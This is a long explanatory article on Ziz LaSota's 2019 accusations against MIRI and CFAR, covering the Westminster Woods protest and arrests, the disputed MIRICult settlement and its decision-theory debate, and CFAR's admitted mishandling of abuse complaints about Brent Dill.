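# Ziz's accusations against MIRI and CFAR and the organizations' responses

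## Ziz, the two organizations and the protest of November 2019

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are two nonprofits in Berkeley, California. In 2019 the blogger Ziz LaSota and three associates alleged that MIRI had paid a blackmailer to keep sexual accusations quiet, and that CFAR had mishandled complaints of abuse and discriminated against trans women. They made these accusations in blog posts, in a mass email and, on 15 November 2019, while blockading a CFAR reunion. A SWAT team responded to the blockade, and police arrested four people. CFAR answered that most of the complaints were false or hard to follow. People close to the events were still arguing about them in 2026.

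Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its staff work on the danger from AI systems more capable than people. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning. The social circle that grew up around it is centered on the San Francisco Bay Area, and its members call themselves rationalists. CFAR grew out of MIRI in 2012 and runs workshops in which people learn to find and fix their own bad habits, or "bugs". According to SFist's *Four People in Guy Fawkes Masks Scare Sonoma Retreat* (2019), the method draws on AI science and cognitive behavioral therapy, and the workshops also cover threats to human survival, including AI. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had earlier worked at the Singularity Institute, and the two organizations had largely the same donors and friends, so a quarrel with one easily came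 to involve the other.

LaSota first came to this circle as an admirer. She read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fiction, earned a computer engineering degree in Alaska in 2013, and moved to the Bay Area hoping to take part. She gave money to MIRI and attended a CFAR workshop. She met Gwen Danielson (who uses the pronoun "they") at a LessWrong meetup in Berkeley, and in 2017 the two started Rationalist Fleet, a plan to house people working on AI safety cheaply on boats. Danielson wrote in a 2026 LessWrong post, *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, that the early essays on LaSota's blog, Sinceriously, partly continued CFAR's ideals and also argued against a habit common among rationalists at the time, that of threatening themselves to make themselves work.

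Relations with CFAR then went bad. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship, but a committee overruled her. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events, though the two sides disagree about why. Danielson, a friend writing years later in LaSota's defense, attributes the change in LaSota to what she took for corruption among "many people she had deeply and naively trusted".

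### The email and the blockade

CFAR had booked Westminster Woods, a camp in the redwoods near Occidental in Sonoma County, for a weekend reunion of people who had attended its workshops. A commenter under Danielson's post, who was due to drive up later that Friday, recalled that LaSota's group had bought tickets a few days earlier and that CFAR had refunded them and withdrawn the invitation. If so, the four knew before they set out that CFAR did not want them there. Danielson, who had spoken at the same event before, describes a plan to hold a "peaceful but annoying protest" and give talks on mental techniques, building off-grid vehicles to live and work in, and what troubled them about the community.

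At 3:36 that morning LaSota sent a mass email with the subject line "Fall of MIRI and CFAR". The time comes from LessWrong's *Westminster Woods Protest*, a wiki entry that cites court records but carries a warning that an AI wrote most of its text. The entry describes the recipients as members of CFAR and MIRI, while a commenter under Danielson's post remembered them as more than a hundred people going to the reunion. In the email, LaSota accused both organizations of ethical breaches and urged readers to take their hopes elsewhere "If you do not want to die with this plague consuming our world".

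Whether that was a threat depends a good deal on what the reader already feared. Read literally, it urges people to abandon two institutions, and the "plague" is what causes the dying. The same commenter pointed out that the phrase about dying appears twice, among metaphors and links to long, difficult blog posts, and thought this reason enough to take the possibility of weapons seriously. Another commenter judged some private emails from the same week notably more threatening, though still ambiguous. People who call the email menacing sometimes also cite a remark by LaSota in favor of killing, but she wrote it in 2022, so it could not have contributed to the alarm in 2019.

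LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alex Leatham, who goes by Somni, arrived to protest that afternoon. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office reported in *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019) that the call for help came at about 3:40 pm. A small bus and a box truck blocked the two driveways, and a Toyota Prius was near the main office. All four wore black hooded robes, black gloves, silicone shoe covers and Guy Fawkes masks. Two carried radios, one wore a body camera and one had pepper spray. The caller also reported a person with a gun.

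That last detail determined the scale of the police response. Deputies detained an unarmed man who claimed to be a reporter, then three of the robed protesters, then the fourth. A SWAT team searched the camp building by building while a helicopter circled and the highway patrol closed the road. The bomb squad checked the vehicles. Officers used an armored vehicle to carry out about 36 people who had been hiding, and evacuated some 50 in all. They found no gun during the operation, which lasted around four hours.

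Schoolchildren unconnected to CFAR were also at the camp. The Press Democrat, in *Deputies working to identify suspects in Camp Meeker incident* (2019), reported that 24 children from Marin County were on a ropes course about a mile from the adults the protesters had come to confront. The children left in the armored vehicle before the search ended. A sheriff's lieutenant told the paper that hiding, and then riding out through an unsecured scene, had been traumatic for them.

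### Where the accounts differ

Some discrepancies are ordinary errors of early reporting. *Incoherent protesters in Guy Fawkes masks barricade California campground, cops say* (Sweeney, 2019) gave the time of the call as 6 pm. *Weird goings on at Westminster Woods*, in The Healdsburg Tribune, opened with the arrest of "five men" but then named four people. The fifth was the supposed reporter. The Press Democrat quoted the lieutenant as saying this man had belonged to the group and broken away when he saw what the others were doing. Two days later the Sheriff's Office wrote only that he had claimed to be a reporter and had committed no crime.

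Danielson writes that the group was "SWATted", meaning that someone made a hoax call to send armed police after them. Early reports suggest that the report of a gun was a mistake instead. According to The Press Democrat, camp staff said they had seen one of the group with what they believed was a firearm; Sweeney attributed the sighting to a bystander. The commenter who was driving up that day offered the guess that CFAR had warned the camp about people it had turned away, and that the staff panicked when they saw robes and masks. Frightened employees fit the known facts better than a hoaxer does, and no account identifies a caller who knew the report was false.

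The police and the protesters contradict each other about the blockade. The Sheriff's Office wrote that the vehicles prevented anyone from leaving. Danielson replies that people could and did walk past them, that the four stood about 300 feet from the nearest building, across a creek, and that they spoke only to camp staff. Danielson also denies having known that children would be there or having seen any.

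Accounts of the arrests also differ. Deputies described the four as physically combative and incoherent, and had to identify them by fingerprints. Danielson says they were following advice from lawyers on YouTube and kept to a few stock phrases, such as asking whether they were free to go. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a suspect who answers every question with the same phrase and will not give a name may well seem incoherent to a deputy. But the advice does not explain the physical resistance the deputies reported.

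CFAR at first described the protest more mildly than the Sheriff's Office did. Adam Scholl, one of the organizers, wrote on Facebook the next day that the four had been protesting "for reasons we don't fully comprehend". SFist quoted him calling the incident "aggressive but non-violent protest theatre", while the Sheriff's Office said the protesters "were not peaceful". Scholl told alumni that it was "totally reasonable" to stay away, and the reunion resumed on Saturday. CFAR also told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had previously asked two of the four not to attend its events because of "prior erratic behavior", a phrase quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry.

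### The criminal case and the lawsuit

Deputies arrested all four on suspicion of three felonies (child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy) and three misdemeanors (resisting arrest, trespassing, and wearing a mask while committing a crime). Bail was $50,000 each, which Borhanian paid on the Saturday. According to LessWrong's entry, by 19 November the district attorney had reduced some of the felonies to misdemeanors and bail had fallen to $10,000 for some of the defendants, after which Danielson and LaSota were also released.

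The case lasted more than six years. Danielson broke with the group in March 2022, moved across the country and stayed away from Sonoma County for fear of death threats. They returned in early 2025, once Michelle Zajko, whom they held responsible for the worst of these threats, was in jail. By Danielson's account, on 12 August 2025 the judge dismissed the child endangerment and false imprisonment charges because there was not enough basis for a trial, and accepted that Danielson had not known about the children before arriving. In 2026 Danielson pleaded no contest, which allows a conviction without an admission of guilt, to trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest. Danielson still maintains that the protest broke no law, but regrets how the group went about it.

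If Danielson reports the ruling correctly, it undercuts the two most serious accusations the police made in 2019, at least against Danielson. It did not clear the others, and Danielson wrote in the comments that LaSota still faced the original protest charges.

The protesters also accused the police of mistreating them. Danielson alleges sexual assault, deliberate medical harm, and the denial of food, water and a lawyer, and says that LaSota and Leatham suffered worse. Danielson mentions a lawsuit but no judgment or settlement, and complains that nobody investigated or charged the officers. The allegations therefore rest on the protesters' own accounts. They concern the sheriff's deputies and the county jail, and do not involve CFAR or MIRI.

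People around LaSota, whom the press calls "Zizians" (they do not use the name), have since been linked to six violent deaths. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, the group's landlord in Vallejo, shot Borhanian dead during what he described as an attack on him. Prosecutors charged two others, including Leatham, with murder on the theory that the attack had caused the death, and the trial is due to start in January 2027. Michelle Zajko's parents were killed in Pennsylvania on 31 December 2022, and *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) reported in June 2026 that prosecutors had charged her. In January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death, and three days later the Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, died in a shootout in Vermont. One person is charged with Lind's murder, and another has pleaded not guilty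 in the Maland case, in which federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. LaSota faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself in the federal gun case. The deaths came years after the 2019 accusations and are not evidence for or against them.

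### What the protesters alleged

Deputies found a written plan for the protest at the camp, along with flyers aimed at both CFAR and MIRI. SFist printed a passage from the flyer that concerns CFAR's work and doesn't mention abuse. According to the flyer, CFAR's staff "do not appreciably develop novel rationality/mental tech", despite what their website claims, and the organization's founding premise, that people lacked "the tools to think", was "falsified long ago".

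This complaint is about whether a nonprofit delivers what it advertises. A donor might care about it a great deal, but it does not allege that anyone was wronged, and settling it would require an agreed test of what counts as a new technique. Danielson came for a similar reason, and recalls being chiefly troubled by "inefficiency and stagnation" among Bay Area rationalists. Danielson believes the planned talks could have changed the community's course some years sooner. A commenter who was otherwise harsh about the protest conceded that CFAR had real problems before it. Similar complaints were that the two organizations ignored animal welfare and that MIRI was speeding up the technology it warned about. Danielson has since withdrawn the second complaint.

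The allegations were not resolved on LessWrong. A moderator there deleted six comments by LaSota and Danielson and banned both for three months. In a note that a reader later copied under Danielson's post, the moderator cited their aggressive behavior and expressly declined to judge the allegations. A CFAR staff member wrote that some people were looking into the complaints and that a public thread was the wrong place for the details.

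Three of the accusations differ from the rest because they allege harm to particular people or the concealment of it. The first is that CFAR discriminated against trans women, including LaSota. The second is that CFAR failed people who complained of abuse, especially in the case of Brent Dill, a man in its social circle. The third is that MIRI gave in to blackmail to suppress accusations of statutory rape. Danielson remembers the third as LaSota's "pet issue", and in 2026 still maintained that the payment had taken place but professed no strong opinion on whether the underlying crime had occurred.

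## The charge that MIRI paid blackmail

The blackmail charge goes back to the MIRICult site, which accused people at MIRI of statutory rape and other misconduct. LaSota alleged that MIRI had misused donors' money to pay blackmail and had silenced whistleblowers, and that rationalist forums then banned her for saying so. Some people who reject the charge as a whole now accept that a former employee ran a campaign against MIRI and that MIRI gave him money to end it. But nobody in the later arguments has offered evidence of the sexual misconduct beyond the site itself. Nobody in those arguments has cited a public statement by MIRI either.

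According to a LessWrong writer's memoir, Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, confirmed to LaSota that MIRI had settled with a disgruntled former employee over a slanderous website. One reader, who had dismissed LaSota's claims about MIRI as delusions, was startled enough by this account to reconsider all of them. That was probably an overreaction, since Vassar did not confirm what the site alleged.

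### The dispute with the former employee

The accounts on LessWrong of the settlement are secondhand. In 2023 a commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's developers, described what he had learned by asking around. He wrote that the former employee was behind MIRICult, probably because MIRI had refused to give him his old job back. A threatened lawsuit probably cost the man a lot in legal fees, and it ended with both sides signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The commenter did not think the man had been "paid out" and was quite confident that he had not ended up richer. He wrote that some sentences on the MIRICult site were true, but "basically all the salacious claims are completely made up".

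In 2026, a commenter on Danielson's post gave a fuller chronology, warning that it was only his memory of what someone had told him in about 2016. By his account, the man left the Singularity Institute for another opportunity, which fell through, and the institute declined to rehire him. He demanded a refund of all his donations. When the institute refused, he promised to make life hard for it, and harassment followed until the two sides reached a legal settlement. Another commenter said that for more than six months the man had impersonated people at MIRI and called the police to their houses at night. In that commenter's view, the sexual accusations were one part of a longer campaign, and Danielson was naive or deceptive to treat them as its center.

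The threat described in these accounts is vaguer than the charge implies. The man reportedly demanded a refund and threatened to cause trouble. In 2023, one commenter mentioned a "blackmail scheme" alongside the employment dispute, but called their own understanding unreliable and second-hand. Nobody reports the terms on which he offered to keep quiet about sexual misconduct.

Accounts of whether MIRI paid have changed over time. In the 2023 thread, a reader noticed that "he didn't end up with more money than he started with" was oddly specific, and guessed that MIRI had paid the man less than he had spent. The commenter who had used the phrase didn't know, but mentioned a rumor that the man had wanted his donations back. By 2026, the person who described the harassment was saying outright, in the thread under Danielson's post, that MIRI had paid "a relatively small sum of money". A commenter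 on the same side put the figure at $20,000 to $60,000, recalling that MIRI's tax filings for the year left little room for a larger payment. That figure is inferred from MIRI's budget, and no one has cited a record of the payment. Still, these people were arguing against Danielson and had no obvious reason to concede a payment that never happened.

If the money was a refund, the word "blackmail" fits less well. One critic of MIRI in the 2026 thread agreed but doubted that a simple refund would have come with such strict terms of silence.

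MIRI depends on donations, so any money it paid presumably came from donors. LaSota made the much stronger claim that the money was "misappropriated". A nonprofit can settle a legal dispute like any other employer, and nobody in these threads has identified a rule or gift condition that the payment broke.

Two arguments for the truth of the underlying accusations recur in the threads, and both are weak. One is that nobody pays for silence unless the accusations are at least partly true, but months of harassment and a looming lawsuit would give an innocent organization reason enough to pay. The other is that MIRI never denied the accusations. One reader said the lack of comment from Yudkowsky and his colleagues had convinced them. Others replied that NDAs commonly forbid the parties to mention the agreement itself, and one had found such a clause in the standard severance contract at an ordinary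 job. If MIRI signed something similar, it would be silent whether or not the accusations were true. The agreement presumably binds the former employee too, so he can't publicly defend or withdraw his accusations. The commenter who gave the 2023 account thought MIRI had been foolish to sign, because the NDA made the matter much harder to clear up.

The charge also conflates blackmail with settling a legal claim, which the law treats separately. One commenter explained that in the United States it is blackmail to ask for money in return for not alleging statutory rape on a website, but lawful to ask for money in return for not alleging unfair dismissal in a civil court, even if the claim is weak. A lawyer who helped with the blackmail would be committing a crime, so the lawyers here would have dealt only with the employment claim, and any settlement would on paper have paid only for dropping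 it. Both sides' lawyers could estimate the cost of each stage of a lawsuit and negotiate from there, as in any employment case.

A payment like that can be legal and still work as hush money if both parties understand that the harassment will stop once the money is paid. The NDA probably covers the terms and conversations that would show whether they understood it that way.

### Functional decision theory and the case for refusing

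A five-figure settlement with a persistent harasser would be a minor embarrassment for most employers, but MIRI's researchers had developed a theory of rational choice under which giving in to blackmail is a mistake. Under functional decision theory, which MIRI published in a 2017 paper, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people may be able to predict. It should then choose the output that would leave it best off, counting the effects of those predictions.

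In a stylized example, a blackmailer holds a secret whose release would cost the victim $1 million and would also ruin the blackmailer. She wants $1,000, and she is good at predicting how people will respond, so she writes only to people she expects to pay. Someone disposed to pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while someone disposed to refuse never hears from her. Functional decision theory recommends refusing even after the letter arrives, when paying $1,000 looks obviously better than losing $1 million, because her decision to write depended on a prediction of that very choice.

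This works only if her predictions are very accurate. If she misjudges people with probability *e*, someone who would refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and someone who would pay loses (1 − *e*) × $1,000. With these stakes, refusing is better only if she is wrong less than about once in a thousand times, unless a record of refusal also deters later blackmailers.

The case also assumes a blackmailer who would rather do nothing than be refused. The former employee does not seem to have been one, since according to the accounts on LessWrong he was angry and kept up the harassment for months without being paid. A critic in the 2026 thread admitted that the former employee was "plausibly undeterrable" and called MIRI's lapse "a venial sin", but still thought it reflected badly on an organization to work on such a theory and then give in at the first practical test. The critic considered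 the accusation correct in substance but unjustifiably vehement.

The dates complicate the charge of hypocrisy. If the commenter heard the story in about 2016, the settlement came before MIRI published the 2017 paper, so MIRI cannot have been ignoring that paper. Critics can still cite timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that they interpret as having the same implications for blackmail.

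One participant in the 2026 thread assumed that MIRI had pledged never to pay blackmail, but could not say where when asked. Breaking such a pledge would be more serious than failing to follow a theory. A defender of MIRI answered that readers had drawn confident conclusions from Yudkowsky's writing and then tried to enforce them. The participant conceded the point about the pledge but still found it bizarre to deny that giving money to someone who is threatening you is paying him off. Without a pledge, the complaint is that MIRI's staff believed one thing and did another, which is a fair criticism but does not amount to deceiving donors.

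### Gross and net payout

MIRI's defenders argue that it did follow its principles, because blackmailers are motivated by what they gain after covering their own costs. One defender wrote that if a man harasses an organization for nine months and gets $1, nobody will rush to copy him.

A critic in the 2023 thread replied with an example. Alice spends $1.5 million on lawyers to extract $1 million from a victim. She has lost $500,000, so by the net standard the victim has done nothing to encourage blackmail. Bob learns from the case that this victim pays. He finds a better lawyer, who agrees to work for half of whatever Bob gets. Bob extracts another $1 million from the victim and ends up $500,000 ahead. Alice's loss does not deter him, because a later blackmailer can find a cheaper way to do the same thing.

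The defender answered that a victim can adjust to this by estimating how much the other side stands to gain from the threat, erring on the safe side, and then acting so that the threat yields nothing. For example, the victim might warn the blackmailer's acquaintances, or threaten a legal fight in which it is willing to spend money just to leave the other side worse off. The defender had personally followed such a policy, and reported that people at MIRI, when asked, said they had too. This secondhand report is the closest thing to an explanation from MIRI in either thread.

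The critic thought the policy was usually impossible to carry out. A victim doesn't know what the blackmailer is paying his lawyers. If they work for a share of the proceeds, as Bob's lawyer does, he pays them nothing up front, and any payment from the victim leaves him ahead unless the victim can hurt him in some other way. In the example, that harm would have to exceed $500,000, and damage to a reputation is hard to price. The critic also asked why a victim able to inflict such losses would make them depend on the blackmailer's spending at all, since outsiders would see only that the victim sometimes pays.

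Bob is less realistic than he seems, because his plan needs a lawyer who will take half the proceeds of a crime. If the accounts are right, the former employee's largest losses were months of his own time and his professional reputation, and no fee arrangement would have reduced those.

In 2026, the main disagreement was over how much that time was worth. MIRI's defenders said that he could have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in the technology industry. A critic asked readers to imagine someone who could no longer hold such a job and spent 15 hours a week on harassment for six to nine months, expecting $30,000. That comes to between $51 and $77 an hour before legal costs, which is a tolerable wage. The critic added that the people most likely to try blackmail have poor alternatives and little reputation to lose, so a victim should not assume that a blackmailer has given up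 a good salary. A defender replied that almost any business is exploitable by someone willing to put in so much effort for so little, and that there was no reason to think the man had acted rationally. Nobody in the argument knew the size of the payment or the legal bill, so they could not settle whether he profited.

Another commenter objected to the assumption that blackmailers consider only financial gains and losses. In a comic dialogue about a town besieged by Norsemen, one defender proposes paying them to leave, since the siege has already cost the Norsemen more than the town has left to give. Another replies that the Norsemen also want to see the town submit, and that their friends at home will hear about the tribute but not the expenses. If the former employee was driven by resentment over losing his job, a settlement could have satisfied him even if he lost money overall.

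### The open letter of 2021

An open letter published in 2021 brought the charge to people with no connection to those involved. It quoted, among others, a longtime supporter who had given MIRI almost $50,000. A commenter who defended the letter on LessWrong argued that MIRI's research rested on its claims about decision theory, so the payment showed that the organization would not act on its beliefs when it mattered. The commenter also said that some funders had been sure MIRI would never pay and were upset to learn that it had.

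As evidence, the commenter said that they trusted a few of the people involved and cited their own experience of living in the Bay Area. They also wrote that several donors had been upset enough to stage a protest, apparently meaning the one at Westminster Woods. LaSota had given money to MIRI, so the description is accurate but incomplete. The protesters were also the accusers, so their protest is not independent support for the accusation.

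A reader from outside the community replied that they could not judge what had happened. They did not think settling with a blackmailer was obviously terrible, and they suspected that funders and advisers had limited MIRI's options. Even if the letter was right, they saw no overwhelming reason to stop supporting MIRI, whose technical work they thought was good.

### The bans and the alleged warning

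LaSota wrote on her blog that rationalist platforms had banned her for revealing the cover-up, but she left a placeholder where the platforms' names should have been. Only LessWrong's ban can be checked. It followed a December 2019 thread where CFAR's staff took questions from the public.

Critical questions were allowed in the thread. Ben Pace complained there that at least a quarter of the people at CFAR events had probably not read LessWrong's founding essays, and that he increasingly felt the same gap among CFAR's staff. One of the staff called this their favorite question so far. About a month after LaSota and Danielson were arrested, the moderators banned them until 19 March, planning to use the three months to decide on a longer-term policy. The moderator's note cited aggressive behavior, but Habryka later said the reason was that they had kept spamming the thread. The note described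 the deleted allegations as directed at CFAR and did not mention MIRI or blackmail, so it gives little support to LaSota's claim that she was banned for exposing the payment.

She also wrote that Habryka had told her it would be inappropriate to post about the matter on LessWrong and had suggested that her claim was defamation. Habryka replied that he did not believe he had said anything about defamation and that he opposes libel suits in almost any circumstance. He did not address whether he had called such a post inappropriate. He said that, as far as he knew, LessWrong had taken no other action against the group. He added that he would probably ban them again, but would not ban anyone for writing up the MIRICult affair, even if they included false accusations.

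By then, Habryka had written several pages about it in a private Facebook thread. One reader asked why nobody had mentioned the NDA in public sooner, when a single sentence about it would have answered much of what LaSota was saying. The complaint is reasonable, because people with the right friends could hear the other side years before anyone else, while outsiders had mostly LaSota's version.

In 2026 a LessWrong moderator left Danielson's post up but said that the site would not accept further posts from them, except perhaps concrete details of what had happened around LaSota. The moderator cited fear of violence after the killings linked to people around LaSota. Danielson could still comment under the post, and MIRI's defenders described the payment most openly in the comments there.

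## The charge that abuse complaints were mishandled

LaSota and Danielson accused CFAR of failing people who reported abuse, but it is hard to establish whom they meant. According to *The Zizians*, an anonymous website that Danielson considers a smear, LaSota's last posts before the protest accused MIRI and CFAR of sexual and financial crimes. In *Net Negative*, a post on Sinceriously, LaSota alleges that a senior person at a CFAR workshop helped to hide the accusation of statutory rape made on the MIRICult site.

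At the 2016 workshop, LaSota was afraid that her efforts to save the world would do more harm than good, and she asked this person to judge her. She would leave the community permanently if the verdict went against her. When she said she was 95 or 98 percent sure that MIRICult was false, the person asked, very cautiously, what if it wasn't. LaSota mostly treated the question as hypothetical at the time. She later decided that it had been a confession, and that the person had used her willingness to be judged to screen out a potential whistleblower.

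A reader quoted in the comments thought a bluff was more likely, since someone hiding a crime would be unlikely to hint at it to anyone they considered unstable. The outcome of the workshop also counts against LaSota's theory, because when she offered to disappear, the person talked her into staying, on condition that she take a course in sharing feelings in a group. LaSota noticed this problem and suggested that the person had been "internally conflicted". But with that explanation, she could have taken either outcome as a sign of a cover-up.

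LaSota also wrote that several people who were involved, or knew those involved, had since told her that the cover-up was real. When a reader asked who had done what and when, she replied that the accounts conflicted and came from "varying degrees of untrustworthy people", and that she had already published everything of note. There is therefore no identifiable complaint whose handling anyone could check.

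*Net Negative* mentions Brent Dill only briefly. LaSota objects to something he wrote about a heroic last stand against the end of the world, and adds in a comment that he was the first person she pictured when someone at the workshop described Satanists. She mentions no complaint against him. His case is still the best-documented test of the general charge, because CFAR received a complaint about him, acted on bad advice and later published an account of its mistakes.

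### Dill's place at CFAR's events

Dill first posted comments on LessWrong in 2012, and two years later he moved into a shared house in Berkeley with other rationalists. He helped run community events, including a solstice celebration and a camp at Burning Man. According to CFAR's March 2019 statement, *CFAR's Mistakes Regarding Brent*, he had been a participant at two CFAR workshops and a volunteer or contractor at three other CFAR programs, and had attended two alumni reunions and at least three parties after workshops.

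He also befriended staff members, by his own account to raise his social standing, and told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they understood at the time as an unwanted offer of help. Many of the staff, including some of his friends, sometimes found him manipulative or unethical, and they kept him out of a number of events. But they did this case by case, without a policy, and nobody looked up what he had written online. CFAR wrote that if they had, they might have learned that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

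CFAR singled out its decision to let Dill help at ESPR, a 2017 summer program for high school students, as particularly unwise. Dill invited a student, a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission to invite the student. Other staff stepped in, though by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe the episode was harmful, and CFAR does not believe that Dill harmed any of the students. CFAR did not invite him to its youth programs again, but it let him keep coming to other events, which it now considers a mistake. The employee left in November 2018, partly because of this incident.

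In a later online discussion, someone asked why the student's good luck in declining should affect how people judge CFAR. Another participant, who had not been there but had heard a lot from people who were, was "basically certain" that staff would have prevented the trip anyway. That is plausible, because staff did intervene. But Dill had still got one employee to take his request about a teenager in CFAR's care to the director.

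### The complaint and the dispute panel

In 2017 CFAR set up the Alumni Community Disputes Council (ACDC), a panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes and recommend action. One of Dill's former partners brought allegations of abuse to the panel in January 2018. In April the panel advised against banning him. CFAR's leaders, Salamon and new executive director Timothy Telleen-Lawton, followed the advice. Dill attended at least two CFAR afterparties after the complaint.

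By CFAR's account, the panel gave it a general summary that left out the abuse allegations to protect privacy. The summary repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release". The panel had not researched how to investigate abuse and had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners to look for a pattern. CFAR took responsibility for both failures and for not noticing how one-sided the summary was.

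CFAR kept referring people to the same panel after the decision on Dill. Its *May Newsletter*, a month later, encouraged alumni to contact the panel about anyone who might be a concern to the community, and its *August Newsletter* recommended the panel again.

In September 2018, three posts on Medium described repeated violations of consent and lasting harm by Dill. The panel responded by emailing a number of people in the community about its investigation. Two days later, CFAR banned Dill provisionally, disbanded the panel and apologized for the email. The panel had named the accuser, who had trusted it to be discreet. It had also presented its advice on a narrow question, whether to ban Dill from CFAR's spaces, as if it were a verdict on him and everyone who accused him. And it had claimed that it already knew everything in the Medium posts when it made its recommendation.

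CFAR's correction of that last claim was itself misleading. In September it wrote that the panel had not known of the behavior described in the posts. In March it wrote that the complaint filed with the panel had contained most of the information in the first post, but not the information in the other two. Both statements can be true if the September statement refers to the three posts together. But a reader in September would have concluded that the panel had known nothing about the behavior, when it had heard much of the first account and still recommended no ban.

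### What CFAR admitted

The September ban was explicitly "not a statement of judgment". In CFAR's January 2019 newsletter, staff wrote that they had been working to understand what had happened and which mistakes were theirs. By March, CFAR had called the allegations credible and said it believed that Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners".

CFAR conceded that it had enough evidence, long before the Medium posts, to suspect that Dill might be harmful, and that failing to investigate was a mistake even allowing for hindsight. His presence at CFAR events had probably given him social standing. Without the posts, people might have trusted him more, believing that an impartial panel had cleared him.

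CFAR denied that it had known about the abuse. It wrote that most of its staff had been wholly unaware of the allegations until they became public, and that all of them had been unaware of substantial parts. It also declined to take most of the blame for what Dill did. Some people who read a draft had advised against publishing it, because such a long and detailed confession would imply that CFAR was largely responsible. CFAR said its mistakes had caused "significant harm in expectation", meaning that they raised the risk of harm whether or not any followed. It knew of no serious harm from Dill's dealings with CFAR. But many people had said that they met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because he was there, and CFAR admitted that it would not be surprised if someone had been hurt as a result.

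The reforms were modest. CFAR promised to be more cautious about whom it invited, and adopted policies that made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or raise a concern. Several employees felt that Dill had manipulated them, so CFAR also wanted procedures that would work even when the people following them were being manipulated. It did not announce a replacement for the old panel. People who did not want to approach CFAR directly could send information to Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

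Because of the controversy, CFAR also did not run a fundraiser in 2018. In April 2019 the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, gave it $150,000 to help with the shortfall.

### Negligence or concealment

By CFAR's own account, someone came forward with allegations that CFAR now believes, and the process it had set up failed that person. This supports the general charge that CFAR mishandled complaints, but not the charge of a cover-up, which would require that people who knew about the abuse deliberately hid it.

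The panel came closest to doing that. It knew of the allegations but left them out of a report that made Dill look good. The panel cited privacy, but it could have disclosed in a confidential report to two people that the complaint concerned abuse, without identifying anyone. It then named the accuser in an email to a much larger audience. People deliberately protecting Dill might have behaved this way, but so might three volunteers who were badly out of their depth, which is how CFAR saw them. The email fits the second explanation better, since it drew attention to the panel's role and got the panel disbanded within days.

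The evidence that CFAR's leaders did not know comes from CFAR, and no outside investigator has published findings on the point. But CFAR's March statement includes a good deal that an organization intent on protecting its reputation would probably have left out, such as the Burning Man invitation and Dill's friendships with staff.

In 2021 the statement's lead author wrote on LessWrong that he and Salamon had spent "low-hundreds of hours" investigating and thinking about the affair. In his opinion, the statement made CFAR look much more culpable than it was, because they had worried so much about slanting it in CFAR's favor and had asked so many blunt friends to check the drafts. He also wrote that neither CFAR nor MIRI had required staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that CFAR's staff criticized it more often than they praised it.

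One reader was surprised by this, having thought that CFAR revealed as little as it could and took a harsher line on Dill only as public pressure grew. Another said the two were probably thinking of different documents, the reader of CFAR's first responses in 2018 and the author of its long statement in 2019. A third accepted that the long statement was candid but objected that it took six months. In this critic's view, CFAR must have known in September that Dill had worked at its events, that he had friends on the staff and what had happened at the youth camp, but had been coy about all of it. The critic, like many others, had written to CFAR's leaders to urge a fuller account.

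This is the strongest argument that CFAR itself concealed something. But it concerns how much CFAR disclosed about its ties to Dill once the allegations were public, and disclosing them slowly and partially is less serious than suppressing a report of abuse.

The same critic doubted that the reforms had worked. CFAR's progress report for 2019 at first didn't mention Dill. After the critic complained, CFAR added a sentence saying it had reformed its "hiring, admissions and conduct policies". Without questioning the sincerity of the effort, the critic asked what exactly had changed and suggested that an outside body review it. That seems a fair request, since CFAR had just admitted to trusting a flattering report from its own panel.

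### Dill's defenders

Dill still has supporters. In *Brent Dill*, the pseudonymous blogger Defender (2026) wrote that Dill "didn't do anything wrong", then immediately corrected himself, saying that Dill obviously had done something wrong but that the public story about him was mostly invented. Defender claims that many people know what really happened but that none will publicly stand behind it, partly because it involves damaging private information about public figures.

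Defender relies instead on people who know Dill's version. He says CFAR hired one of them to document the affair. Another reports that Dill's account has hardly changed in years and sounded highly sincere. Defender has also spent time with Dill, welcomed him into his own community and found him no more dangerous than other forceful people.

None of this addresses the former partners' accounts. Defender does not go through them or publish Dill's, so readers cannot compare the two sides. A consistent story may be true or just well rehearsed, and the panel had already been taken in by stories that Dill told often. Dill's good behavior among friends in 2026 is weak evidence of how he treated his partners before 2018. Defender concedes that some of the negative claims are true, says it's very hard to tell from outside which ones, and leaves that to a journalist or a lawyer. CFAR's conclusion carries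 more weight because it went against CFAR's own interest and against a man some of its staff had considered a friend.

### Danielson's reassessment

Danielson set out their own charges a few months after the protest in a post called "Case Study: CFAR". In 2026 Danielson called the post imperfect, but the best they could do while more traumatized than they had ever been. They regretted what they had written about two people, which they called "a wrong action", and no longer agreed with some of what they had said about MIRI. They had also come to think that what alarmed them was part of a wider trend in society, not just among rationalists. They largely stood by the rest, and still believed that a number of people in the community, many of them CFAR employees, had behaved deplorably.

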